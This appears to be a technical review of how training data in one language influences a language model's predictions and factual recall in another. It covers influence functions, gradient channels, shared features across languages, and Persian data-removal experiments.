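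influence(z) = Σₑ cos(∇L(q, θₑ), ∇L(z, θₑ))

Here q is the test example, θₑ is the model's parameters after epoch e (one pass through the training data), and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Unlike an influence function, this score does not correct for curvature.

In one of their examples, the test item was a pair of Spanish sentences that listed a man's professional memberships in different orders, which makes them paraphrases. The three most influential training examples were in German, English and French. They were about the languages someone speaks and the sponsors of a festival, but each was also a pair of sentences that differed mainly in the order of a list.

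Models relied most on examples in the test language, but they also relied heavily on examples in other languages. In the paraphrase task, Choenni and colleagues doubled the amount of data in one language at a time. For every language except Korean, more than half of the 100 most influential examples still came from other languages.

If language made no difference and the five languages were equally represented, 80 percent of the top examples would come from languages other than the test language. If the test language had twice as much data as each of the others, that share would be 67 percent. A share somewhere above half therefore shows a good deal of sharing between languages, but also a preference for the test language. Korean examples made up about 13 percent of the most influential ones on average, compared with the 20 percent we would expect if language didn't matter.

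Even that 13 percent may partly reflect shared words. Only about 11 percent of these Korean examples were entirely in Korean script. The rest also contained other scripts, for instance in names left in the Latin alphabet, and Choenni and colleagues suggest this mixing may have linked them to the other languages.

Sharing between languages increased during fine-tuning. After the second epoch, the proportion of top examples in the test language began to fall in both tasks with parallel data. The model stayed the same size throughout, so this doesn't show that a larger model would share more.

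In the entailment task, 58 to 62 percent of the examples from other languages were translations of influential examples in the test language, compared with only 31 to 46 percent in the paraphrase task. Parallel data may exaggerate the sharing between languages, since translated training sets have less variety than texts that people wrote independently. In the review task, where the data was not parallel, models relied on the test language roughly 10 percentage points more.

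Choenni and colleagues then removed Korean from the paraphrase data and retrained the model. Its accuracy on Korean was still 74 percent without any Korean fine-tuning data. Only 5 percent of the new top-ranked examples for Korean were translations of the old Korean ones, and only 4 percent of the previously influential examples in other languages appeared again. The figures for Spanish were 14 and 13 percent. A search through one model's training data is therefore a poor guide to what a model would rely on if the top-ranked texts were missing.

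#### How far the method shapes the result

Each language's share depends on how the researchers scale the gradients. When Choenni and colleagues tried a related method without normalising them, Korean examples ranked highest suspiciously often. With normalised gradients, Korean had less influence on the other languages than its share of the data would suggest. Normalising helps because a few examples with unusually large gradients can otherwise dominate every ranking. But the exact percentages are hard to trust when this choice can move a language from the top of the list towards the bottom.

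Classification also makes it easier for influence to cross between languages, because the possible answers are the same in all of them. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote the questions from five English benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data, so that they could vary the task and the format separately. Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4, after a correction for noise, for different tasks in similar formats, and about zero for the same task in different kinds of format.

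A Spanish example and a German one might therefore get a high influence score as a pair partly because both have the answer "paraphrase". Choenni and colleagues mention that the most influential examples often had the same label as the test example. To check their rankings, they retrained the model without the top 100 examples, and its confidence in the correct answer fell. This shows that the examples mattered as a group, but not whether that was because of their content or their label. Kim and colleagues used only English data and did not study this classifier, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

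The answer to a factual query changes with the language, from "Warsaw" to "바르샤바", so a shared label can't help. The fine-tuning results show that a multilingual model can apply what it learns from a German example to a Spanish one, but not that it learned where Curie was born from a Korean page during pretraining. Choenni and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

### Work since 2023

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the translated-query experiment on models larger than 52 billion parameters or with a wider set of facts. Later studies cover only parts of the question. For example, the translation-matching test in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* uses benchmark questions rather than pretraining texts.

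Two papers reuse the measure from Choenni and colleagues. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) applies it to parts of a network that specialise in particular languages. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) applies it to changes in the cultural values a model expresses after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning in different languages produced the same change, fewer than 5 percent of the most influential examples were translations of each other, so a translation of an influential text need not be influential. For a given fine-tuning language, however, the model tended to rely on the same examples regardless of the test language. This fits the 2023 finding that texts that matter for a query can also matter for its translation.

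*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) compares the gradients of sentences with those of their translations. In models trained on English and French, the average cosine between the two was only 0.04 or 0.05 when the languages had separate vocabularies, and between 0.14 and 0.17 when they shared the tokens they had in common. Shared tokens therefore seem to make gradients more similar even when the texts already have the same meaning. But gradients can be similar without shared tokens. In models trained on two copies of English with different tokens, the cosine reached 0.53 when one copy made up 90 percent of the data, compared with 0.07 when the split was even. These comparisons don't include a curvature correction, so they can't be treated as influence scores.

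For pretraining, the closest extension of attribution is *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which examines how a multilingual model moves from copying a word to translating it. It divides the change in the model's loss among training examples and parameters, then adds up the scores for each type of data, including parallel text. This suits the study of translation as a skill, but it doesn't identify which texts the model learned a particular fact from.

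*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without documents that contain two languages. Such documents could teach a model that "Warsaw" and "바르샤바" are the same city. On XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, removing them lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 30.4 to 27.5 percent. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the English-French models did about equally well with or without them. Most transfer between languages therefore doesn't seem to depend on texts that put the two side by side. However, neither test measures recall of facts from pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that such recall depends mainly on how often a fact appears in the training data, with a limited extra benefit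 from other languages.

The best recent evidence on model size is *ATLAS* (2025), which measures how much training on one language helps or harms a model in another. For pairs that help each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, the benefit increased modestly with the number of parameters, in the same direction as the 2023 result. Longer training barely changed the gap between these pairs and pairs that interfere with each other, such as English and Chinese. But the study scores whole languages, so it can't distinguish the benefit of shared grammar and vocabulary from that of shared facts.

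## How training on one text can change predictions about another that shares no words

Training on an English sentence can change what a model predicts in Korean because the model uses the same parameters for both. Each training step adjusts those parameters, and the adjustment remains when the model reads other text. For a single small step, we can calculate the effect on another text from the gradients. This calculation also shows where shared words matter.

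### One training step

Suppose a model takes one training step on a text z. The step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient of the loss:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the parameters move only slightly, the change in the log-probability of the query's answer is close to its gradient multiplied by the movement:

f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀ (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇f(θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

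The last expression is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is the influence function without the curvature correction. An influence function estimates where training would have ended up with an extra copy of the text, while this formula estimates the effect of the next training step. The tail-patch score measures much the same effect by taking that step.

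A parameter adds to the total only if both texts have a nonzero gradient for it. If a network kept English and Korean in separate parameters, every product would be zero, and training on one language could not improve predictions in the other.

### Two channels

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, by Yi Ren, Wenlong Deng and colleagues, splits this inner product into a part from the last matrix of the network and a part from everything before it. The earlier part of the network turns the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last matrix, the output matrix W, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which we call the token's output vector. The inner product of h with a token's output vector is the token's score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities p.

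To make the correct token y more likely, a training step has to raise its score and lower the others. The push on the scores is

g = e_y − p

where e_y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token therefore gets a push of 1 − p(y), and every other token j gets −p(j). If the model already predicts the token with near certainty, there is almost no push.

Let u stand for a position in the training text and o for one in the query. The gradient for the output matrix is a table in which each entry is a token's push multiplied by one number from the hidden state. The inner product of two such tables is simply (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u). For the rest of the network, the push first has to pass back through the output matrix, which turns it into Wᵀg. The whole change is then

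η [ (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + (Wᵀg_o)ᵀ J_o J_uᵀ (Wᵀg_u) ]

where the matrices J_o and J_u describe how the two hidden states respond to the remaining parameters. Up to this point, the only approximation is that the step is small.

The J matrices are too large to compute routinely, so Ren and colleagues simplify. They treat each layer as a matrix that multiplies its input and adds the result to the hidden state, and they ignore the way one layer's output alters the work of later layers. The second part becomes

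η (Wᵀg_o) · (Wᵀg_u) × [ Σ_ℓ (h_ℓ,o · h_ℓ,u) + κ ]

where h_ℓ is the input to layer ℓ and κ counts the pairs of matching tokens in the two contexts.

The first part is a direct channel, which works only if the two texts push on the same output tokens. The second channel can also work when they push on different tokens, because multiplying by W replaces each token with its output vector, and pushes on two tokens can agree if their vectors point in similar directions. In both channels, similar hidden states make the effect stronger.

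Shared words still affect the second channel through κ, a term that comes from the input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens when the model reads them. A training step changes a token's embedding only if the token occurs in the training text, so κ depends on the words the two texts share. Ren and colleagues find that κ is usually small. Rankings with and without it were almost identical, with a rank correlation usually above 0.999.

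The second channel also favours texts with the same answer, since a token's output vector is always aligned with itself. This helps to interpret the 2023 study, whose scores covered only the multilayer perceptron layers and so left out the output matrix and, with it, the direct channel. The small model's preference for texts that shared words with the query must therefore have come through the rest of the network. Shared words can affect the second channel, though it doesn't require them.

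### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An English training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the Korean query is "프랑스의 수도는", with the answer "파리" (Paris). The vocabulary has only four possible answers, and the model gives equal probability to Paris and London in each language. Each output vector has two coordinates, the first for the city and the second for the language.

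| Token | Probability, English context | Push, English text | Probability, Korean context | Push, Korean query | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 | +0.55 | 0.05 | −0.05 | (1, 0.5) |
| London | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.05 | −0.05 | (−1, 0.5) |
| 파리 (Paris) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 | +0.55 | (1, −0.5) |
| 런던 (London) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.45 | (−1, −0.5) |

For the direct channel, we multiply the two pushes on each token and add the results:

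(0.55)(−0.05) + (−0.45)(−0.05) + (−0.05)(0.55) + (−0.05)(−0.45) = −0.01

The result is slightly negative because training on "Paris" lowers the probability of "파리" a little, since "파리" is a wrong answer in an English sentence. If the query had been in English with the same probabilities as the training text, the result would have been +0.51.

For the second channel, we multiply each output vector by its push and add the results. This gives (1.0, 0.1) for the English text and (1.0, −0.1) for the Korean query. These sums have the same city component and opposite language components, so their inner product is 0.99.

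Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the inner product of the final hidden states is 0.5, and the inner products at the earlier layers add up to 2. The contexts share no tokens, so κ is zero.

- Direct channel: 0.01 × (−0.01) × 0.5 = −0.00005
- Second channel: 0.01 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.0198

The log-probability of "파리" rises by about 0.02, which takes its probability from 45 percent to about 45.9 percent.

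Suppose instead that the model uses one coordinate for English city names and another for Korean ones. The inner product in the second channel falls from 0.99 to −0.01, and training on the English text no longer helps the model predict the Korean one. The texts have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from what the model has learned about the words.

Real models have thousands of coordinates, and many names take several tokens, so the changes for each token add up. Some indirect evidence suggests that real output vectors are aligned across languages. *Translation Heads* (2026) isolates vectors that carry meaning during translation in Google's Gemma 3 models and checks which output tokens they favour. In models with 1 billion parameters or more, the favoured tokens came from several languages and scripts at once. One vector can favour Greek, Thai and Chinese tokens together only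 if their output vectors share some direction.

#### Where the approximation fails

The two-channel formula estimates the size of an effect better than its direction. When Ren and colleagues applied it to models that had not yet trained on the new data, its size estimates had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the exact gradient calculation in a representative case, but it got the sign right only about half the time. About 100 training steps on similar data raised agreement on sign to roughly 70 percent, and to about 90 percent for the largest effects. A wrong sign is a serious error in attribution because it makes a harmful text look helpful.

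The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers generally use optimisers such as AdamW, which scale the step separately for each parameter. This scaling can change the strength of each channel and how the texts rank, but it doesn't create new channels between the texts.

### Matching exam questions to their translations

Ren and colleagues tested their formula on their translation-matching task, which used 50 school maths problems from GSM8K and 40 biology and medicine questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each English item, a method ranked the Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish versions of every item from the same dataset, which made 200 candidates for GSM8K and 160 for MMLU. Its accuracy was the share of its top four candidates that were translations of the English item.

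They compared the formula with four other methods. One ranks texts by how similar their final hidden states are. DataInf and HyperINF approximate influence functions, and LESS compares gradients for a small set of added parameters.

| Method | MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU, Qwen3-4B | MMLU, Llama3.2-3B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
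| Hidden-state similarity | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.150 | 0.370 |
| DataInf | 0.419 | 0.138 | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.175 |
| LESS | 0.469 | 0.188 | 0.319 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.355 |
| HyperINF | 0.694 | 0.356 | 0.606 | 0.370 | 0.450 | 0.645 |
| Direct channel | 0.488 | 0.450 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.689 | 0.830 |
| Both channels | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.745 | 0.930 |

Adding the second channel improved accuracy in all six comparisons. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 0.445 to 0.600 on GSM8K and from 0.488 to 0.625 on MMLU. In the earlier tests, where the texts were all in one language and related texts had similar outputs, the direct channel was already almost perfect and the second added little or nothing. We would expect this pattern if the second channel matters most when the texts share few output tokens.

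The formula was not always the best method. On MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B, HyperINF scored 0.694, or 111 of 160 choices correct, compared with 100 for both channels together. HyperINF also beat DataInf by more than 0.2 in every column, although both approximate the same quantity. An influence method may therefore miss translations that did influence the model because its approximation is poor.

The direct channel did surprisingly well for a method that depends on shared output tokens. The researchers compared the tokens a model was most likely to predict for an English item and for its translations, and found that shared tokens made up less than 15 percent of the total on average. But a maths problem keeps its numerals in translation, so the test reduces shared words without removing them. The numerals probably gave the direct channel something to match, and the hidden states, which also enter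 the direct channel, could then help to pick out the right problem.

A second experiment gave less consistent results. The researchers collected maths problems that a model had answered wrongly and put translated versions, with their answers, into a shared memory. The model then had to find the matching translation for each English question. Adding the second channel raised the share of correct first choices from 0.861 to 1.000 on Llama3.2-3B and from 0.765 to 0.902 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. It lowered the share slightly on two small Qwen models, from 0.484 to 0.468 on one and from 0.431 to 0.392 on the other. The sets were small, with 36 questions for Llama3.2-3B.

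The experiments show that gradients can connect texts across languages, which is necessary for cross-lingual influence on facts. They don't establish how strong that influence is in pretraining, or which pretraining texts taught these small models their biology.

### Why larger models might share more

Influence between languages would grow with model size only if larger models learned more similar output vectors for translated words, or more similar hidden states for translated texts. The formula alone doesn't imply that they do. Most of the evidence concerns hidden states and comes from studies of features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as smallness.

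Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. For each layer, researchers counted the features that were active on both a paragraph and its translation, then divided that count by the number active on either. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, the proportion is 50 out of 150, or one third. As a baseline, they made the same comparison for unrelated paragraphs.

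The improvement was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs. The languages in each pair use different scripts, so shared spellings can't explain it. Anthropic suggests that Claude can therefore learn something in one language and use it in another. This is plausible, but the measurement shows which features are active when the model reads a text, not what the model learns from it. It also compares only two models, which may differ in more than size.

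Open models show how much those other differences can matter. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured sharing on problems each model could solve in all six languages tested. Two of the models had about 4 billion parameters and one had 3 billion.

| Model | Features shared between languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% in all the layers examined |
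| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models gave very similar results even though one is more than twice as large. The gap between Gemma and Llama is far larger than the one Anthropic found between its two models. Some of it may come from the tool that extracts the features, since a modified version raised Qwen's range to 16–69 percent. But it left Gemma's range unchanged and barely raised Llama's.

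A low count of shared features also need not mean weak connections between languages. Llama's count was low, yet the instruction-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter model did best of the three models on the translated maths problems, reaching 0.930 with both channels together. The two measurements evidently capture different things, so even a reliable trend in shared features would be indirect evidence about influence.

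Other comparisons of model size give mixed results. For features related to toxic text, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found somewhat stronger and more stable overlap between languages in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. *ATLAS* found that languages that harm each other's performance in small models do much less harm in larger ones. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, found no such trend. Languages that conjugate their verbs relied on many of the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, but the amount of sharing had no consistent relation to parameter count. This result is about grammar, and facts could behave differently.

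### When a model unifies its languages

The cause is easier to see in a controlled experiment. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 million parameters on facts about where and when invented people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages, each a set of templates made of random tokens. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. They then tested whether a model that had seen a fact in only one language could recall it in the other.

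All the models recalled facts with more than 99 percent accuracy in the language of training, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The models that did well had developed unified representations early in training, meaning that a fact produced similar internal states in both languages. The others went through an early phase in which two sentences produced similar internal states because they were in the same language, even if they stated different facts.

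Blum and colleagues measured this with a language unification score, the average over facts of

sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

where X and Y are sets of sentences that state the same fact in the two languages, and sim is the average cosine similarity of their representations. A score of 1 means that a sentence is as similar to its translations as to rewordings in its own language. Using internal states, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall in the other language. Using gradients, the correlation was 0.94. The second figure is the more relevant one here, because similar gradients are what allow a training step on one sentence to help with another. It connects the calculation for a single step to what a model can recall after full training.

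#### What keeps languages apart

Two properties of the data made a model more likely to separate its languages. The first was how well a text's language predicted the answer. For example, Spanish pages mention Spanish cities more often than German pages do, so a model can use the language alone to improve its predictions. The researchers added new facts that either exaggerated these differences or evened them out. Recall across languages was consistently worst when the differences were exaggerated. Evening them out improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages.

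The second was how easily the model could tell the languages apart. Recall across languages improved when the model read single characters instead of whole words and both languages used lowercase letters. Writing one of the languages in capitals made recall worse again. English and Korean should therefore be a difficult pair, since a single character is enough to identify the Korean script.

Recall across languages also rose substantially when each language had more templates, and so more varied wording, but not when the researchers used ten times as many facts or trained ten times as long. This resembles the benefit of rewording within one language, except that here the variety made it harder to group sentences by language.

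Models with a tenth or ten times as many parameters showed no substantial difference. A larger model therefore won't necessarily unify its languages when its training data favors keeping them separate, though all of these models are tiny, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at billions of parameters. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations can develop even when the training data has no dominant language.

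#### What identical names leave out

People, cities and years had the same spelling in both artificial languages. A sentence and its translation therefore trained the same answer token, so the direct channel was always available. The poorly performing models lacked similar hidden states. To answer a Korean query about Marie Curie, a model must also connect "Warsaw" with "바르샤바", and this experiment can't show whether it would. Blum and colleagues state that their main findings don't depend on the identical spelling. This may be true of the hidden states, but their experiment doesn't test whether output vectors align.

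Shared vocabulary seems to matter in ordinary models. Blum and colleagues studied four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, comparing how much vocabulary each language shared with English with how consistently the model answered factual questions in both languages. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. But languages that share vocabulary with English often resemble it in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't establish that shared vocabulary is the cause.

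### Where a fact's influence lies in the network

The second channel adds up contributions from every layer, but some layers are more likely than others to connect two languages. In the Anthropic comparison, features near the beginning and end of the network were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were the most widely shared. *Qwen-Scope* found the same peak in the middle layers for toxic text.

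The 2023 study divided its influence scores by layer. Averaged across 50 queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread almost evenly through the network, but the pattern differed clearly by kind of query. Influence was concentrated in the middle layers for maths, programming and translation, and in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple factual completions, including the query about the composition of water.

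The researchers also looked for the top texts using only one third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, with the answer "the Consumer Price Index", these were the results:

| Layers used | Top text |
|---|---|
| Lower third | A report on US inflation in July 2018, with repeated mentions of the Consumer Price Index |
| Middle third | An overview of economic indicators such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, without the words "Consumer Price Index" |
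| Upper third | An explanation that India tracks retail inflation with the Consumer Price Index |

The middle layers produced the most abstract match, but that text doesn't state the fact. The text from the upper layers does, and it also repeats the answer's exact words. A match that depends less on wording is therefore not necessarily a better source for a fact, because it may only be about the same subject.

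Languages share features most in the middle layers, but the influence on a simple factual answer is strongest in the upper layers, where shared tokens count for more. This weakens the argument that shared features lead to shared facts, because a larger model could share many more middle-layer features between languages without drawing much more on Korean texts when it answers a factual question in English.

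The objection isn't decisive. Upper layers are not language-specific in every model, since Gemma's sharing was high throughout the layers examined and Qwen's increased with depth. The water query was also one of the two for which English texts gained influence on Korean and Turkish answers as the models grew. Some of that influence may have come through the upper layers despite the change of script. Or it may have come mainly through the middle layers, with a fact depending on different parts of the network when the query and the training text are in different languages. Breaking down the Korean and Turkish scores by layer could distinguish between these explanations.

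## Whether facts learned in one language are recalled in another

Cross-lingual transfer is recall in one language of a fact learned from text in another. Because influence scores are only estimates, successful transfer would be valuable independent evidence that texts in one language influence answers in another. Suppose a model trained mostly on English text can say in Persian where Marie Curie was born. This shows transfer from English only if the model couldn't have found the answer some other way.

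### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the model also saw the fact in Persian texts, many of which probably state it because Curie is so famous. Asking a model about well-known facts in Persian therefore can't show whether it transferred them from another language or learned them separately in both.

A model may also reach the answer through shallow cues. For example, it can guess a Polish city for a person with a Polish name without having learned anything about that person, and the guess will be right if the other options are Lima, Nairobi and Osaka.

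Bilingual and misfiled documents are harder to rule out. Developers sort web pages by language automatically, but some pages contain more than one. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* finds that about 2 percent of a large web corpus mixes English with German, Spanish or French. Of these documents, 14 percent contain translations, such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. Another 72 percent mix languages in other ways, as forum discussions do. The rest mix them by accident, like an English article about forest fires that includes a French notice about Flash Player. A model could therefore learn a "Persian" fact from a page that its developers counted as English.

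Such documents could also help indirectly, by teaching the model which names correspond across languages. Models trained without them averaged 9.8 in translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 22.3 for models trained with them. Restoring only the translated documents raised the score to 20.2. The researchers attribute the drop to lost links between individual words, but they did not test recall from memory.

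### Removing the facts from the Persian data

The most direct test of these explanations is *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, by Romina Oji, Marc Braun and colleagues at Linköping University. They took a model with 572 million parameters, trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English and code to preserve what it had learned. Persian makes this a demanding test because it has a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it.

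For this experiment they built a dataset called SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), which contains 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's place of death. The subjects of 386 facts are known around the world, and those of the other 114 come from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. Every subject had to appear in the Persian corpus often enough for its removal to matter, but not so often that removing it would distort the language. Removing Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have eliminated about 6 percent of the corpus.

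The test gives the model a Persian sentence such as "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and four versions with wrong answers. The model's choice is the version with the highest log-probability, adjusted for length and averaged over five wordings. The test uses two sets of wrong answers. The hard ones are close to the truth, such as other cities in the region that a person's name suggests. The random ones come from other facts with the same relation, so the model can often rule them out using shallow cues.

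The researchers trained the model on the full Persian corpus and on four altered versions of it.

| Persian training data | Reduction in Persian text | Correct in Persian, hard wrong answers | Correct in Persian, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | None | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed, none containing a SIFT subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences removed if they contain both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
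| Every sentence that names a subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Every sentence that names a subject replaced with a neutral one | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| English model without Persian training | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

Before any Persian training, the English model scored 26.0 percent on questions with hard wrong answers, which is a better baseline than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Full Persian training raised the score by 20.6 points, but training on data that never named the subjects raised it by only 6.4 points. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text instead made almost no difference, so the smaller gain came from the missing facts rather than from having less Persian text.

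Deleting only the sentences that contain both subject and answer was too weak a filter, because an article can name a person in one sentence and the city in the next, and the model can still connect them. Among facts that it got wrong in English, the model trained on text filtered this way chose the right Persian answer 30.1 percent of the time, and those answers are unlikely to have come from English. Removing every sentence that names a subject lowered the figure to 24.4 percent, almost the same as for the English model without Persian training.

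#### How much transferred

With every mention of the subjects removed and wrong answer choices that were hard to rule out, the model got 258 of the 500 facts right in English. It also got 103 of those 258 (39.9 percent) right in Persian, so most did not transfer.

Some of the 103 must be lucky guesses. Suppose that a share t of the English facts really transferred, and that the model guessed the others as well as it did the facts it got wrong in English. Then

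t + 0.244 (1 − t) = 0.399

which gives a t of about 0.21. So roughly a fifth of the facts that the model answered correctly in English were available to it in Persian. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the English answers were guesses too, and some facts may be easy to guess in both languages. The second problem seems small. Before Persian training, the English model did only 3.4 points better in Persian on facts that it got right in English than on those it got wrong, compared with 15.5 points after training without the subjects.

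The removal may also have been too thorough. It took away the Persian spelling of Einstein's name along with what Persian texts say about him, so the model first saw the name in the test. In an ordinary corpus, a model could see the name in many contexts even if no Persian text stated the particular fact. The neutral sentences were meant to restore the name without the information, but they lowered accuracy further when the facts were posed as statements. When Oji and colleagues posed the facts as questions instead, the model with neutral sentences did better than the one without any mentions, by 2.9 points when the wrong answers were hard and 5.7 when they were random. It is therefore unclear whether seeing the name helps. The neutral sentences also came from a pool of only 100 for each type of subject, and so much repetition may itself have lowered accuracy.

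The study also includes a model trained only on Persian, with all the facts left in. It scored 35.0 percent on questions with hard wrong answers, barely more than the 32.4 percent of the English model that had never seen the subjects in Persian. An English model also trained on the full Persian corpus scored 46.6 percent. English training therefore seems to help even with facts that Persian texts state. We can't tell how much of this help comes from English statements of the facts, because the English model had also seen far more text and may have been better at learning from Persian.

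Misfiled text is a possible source of error, because the researchers removed sentences only from the Persian corpus and left any Persian that had slipped into the English data. There are signs that some had. When the wrong answers were random, the original English model picked the right Persian answer for 44.2 percent of the facts about Persian subjects that it knew in English, which is hard to explain if it had never seen Persian. With hard wrong answers the figure was 29.2 percent, so it had probably learned only loose associations. If stray text did teach some of the facts, the true rate of transfer is even lower.

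#### Which facts transferred

The facts that transferred were mostly about subjects that English texts mention often. When the subjects were removed from the Persian data and the test used hard wrong answers, the model transferred 41.5 percent of the general facts it knew in English and 25.0 percent of the Persian-related ones, or only six of 24. The main obstacle for Persian-related facts was that the model had not learned most of them in English, where it knew just those 24 out of 114. Their typical subject appeared 284 times in the English corpus, while a typical general subject appeared 196,000 times. In Persian, the two groups were about equally common.

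Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred to Persian at close to the floor rate. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model got 46 to 51 percent of its English facts right in Persian. Even at one to ten million mentions, the rate was only 51 percent, compared with 82 percent when the model had the full Persian corpus. Frequent English mentions seem necessary for transfer, but they don't guarantee it.

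The choice of wrong answers can reverse which group of facts seems to transfer better. With random wrong answers, the Persian-related facts scored higher, at 55.2 percent against 48.7 percent, because a Persian name is a strong hint when only one of the five cities is in Iran.

High accuracy on famous and formulaic facts can be just as misleading about transfer between languages. In Persian, the model trained on the full corpus correctly answered 96 percent of the questions about which country a city is the capital of and 92 percent of those about continents. With the subjects removed, accuracy fell to 48 and 52 percent, because much of the apparent transfer had come from Persian text.

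### Counting how often texts state a fact

To avoid the cost of retraining, other researchers have looked for signs of transfer in existing models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Yihong Liu, Mingyang Wang and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through 1.7 trillion tokens of pretraining. They tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted how many training documents contained both the subject and the answer of each fact in each language.

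Frequency explained most of the recall, with a correlation of 0.93 at the end of training between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it. But the model also recalled many apparently rare facts in languages other than English. Liu and colleagues counted a fact as rare if it fell below the frequency that best separated recalled facts from the rest in that language. In Korean the cut-off was 402 documents, and the model recalled 238 facts below it. In English it recalled only seven facts below that language's cut-off. The researchers conclude that the model had learned most of the rare facts it recalled in other languages in English and transferred them.

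Three other findings fit this conclusion. The English versions of these facts were usually common. When the model got the rare Korean version of a fact right, its internal states for the Korean and English versions were more similar than when it got the Korean version wrong. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model had learned more than 60 percent of these facts within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps, at about the same time as it was learning facts rapidly in English.

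None of this shows that removing the English texts would have changed the answers. The cut-off for "rare" in Arabic was 3,485 documents, so a fact could count as rare after appearing in 3,000 Arabic documents, which is surely enough to learn it from. Many of the facts also belonged to relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a model can do well by guessing.

Document counts are unreliable for languages that share the Latin alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled alike in English and French, so a search finds the same documents for both languages. The researchers find that this doesn't change their overall conclusions, but it is hard to tell how many of the documents counted for an individual French fact were in French.

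A more general weakness is that facts common in one language tend to be common in others. In the Persian experiment, the model did better on subjects that had been frequent in the original Persian corpus, even though every Persian sentence naming a subject had been removed from its training data. The likely reason is that the same subjects were prominent in English. Someone who had only the final model and the original corpus could easily have credited the Persian texts. Removing the sentences avoids this mistake because it changes one source while leaving the other in place. Liu and colleagues agree that establishing causes would require changing the corpus.

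### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

Another approach is to test facts that the training data probably states in only one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built the test *ECLeKTic* from Wikipedia articles that existed in one of 12 languages and had no equivalent in the other 11, such as one about Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages. For example, they test whether a model that can say in German who dubs Brad Pitt can also say so in Korean.

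The study's main measure of transfer is the share of questions a model gets right in the source language that it also gets right in another language. The best models tested in early 2025 scored between 60 and 67 percent. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to about 72 billion parameters, the share rose quickly up to 14 billion, but the next fivefold increase added only about 7 points. Larger models answered more questions correctly in other languages mainly because they knew more of the answers in the source language.

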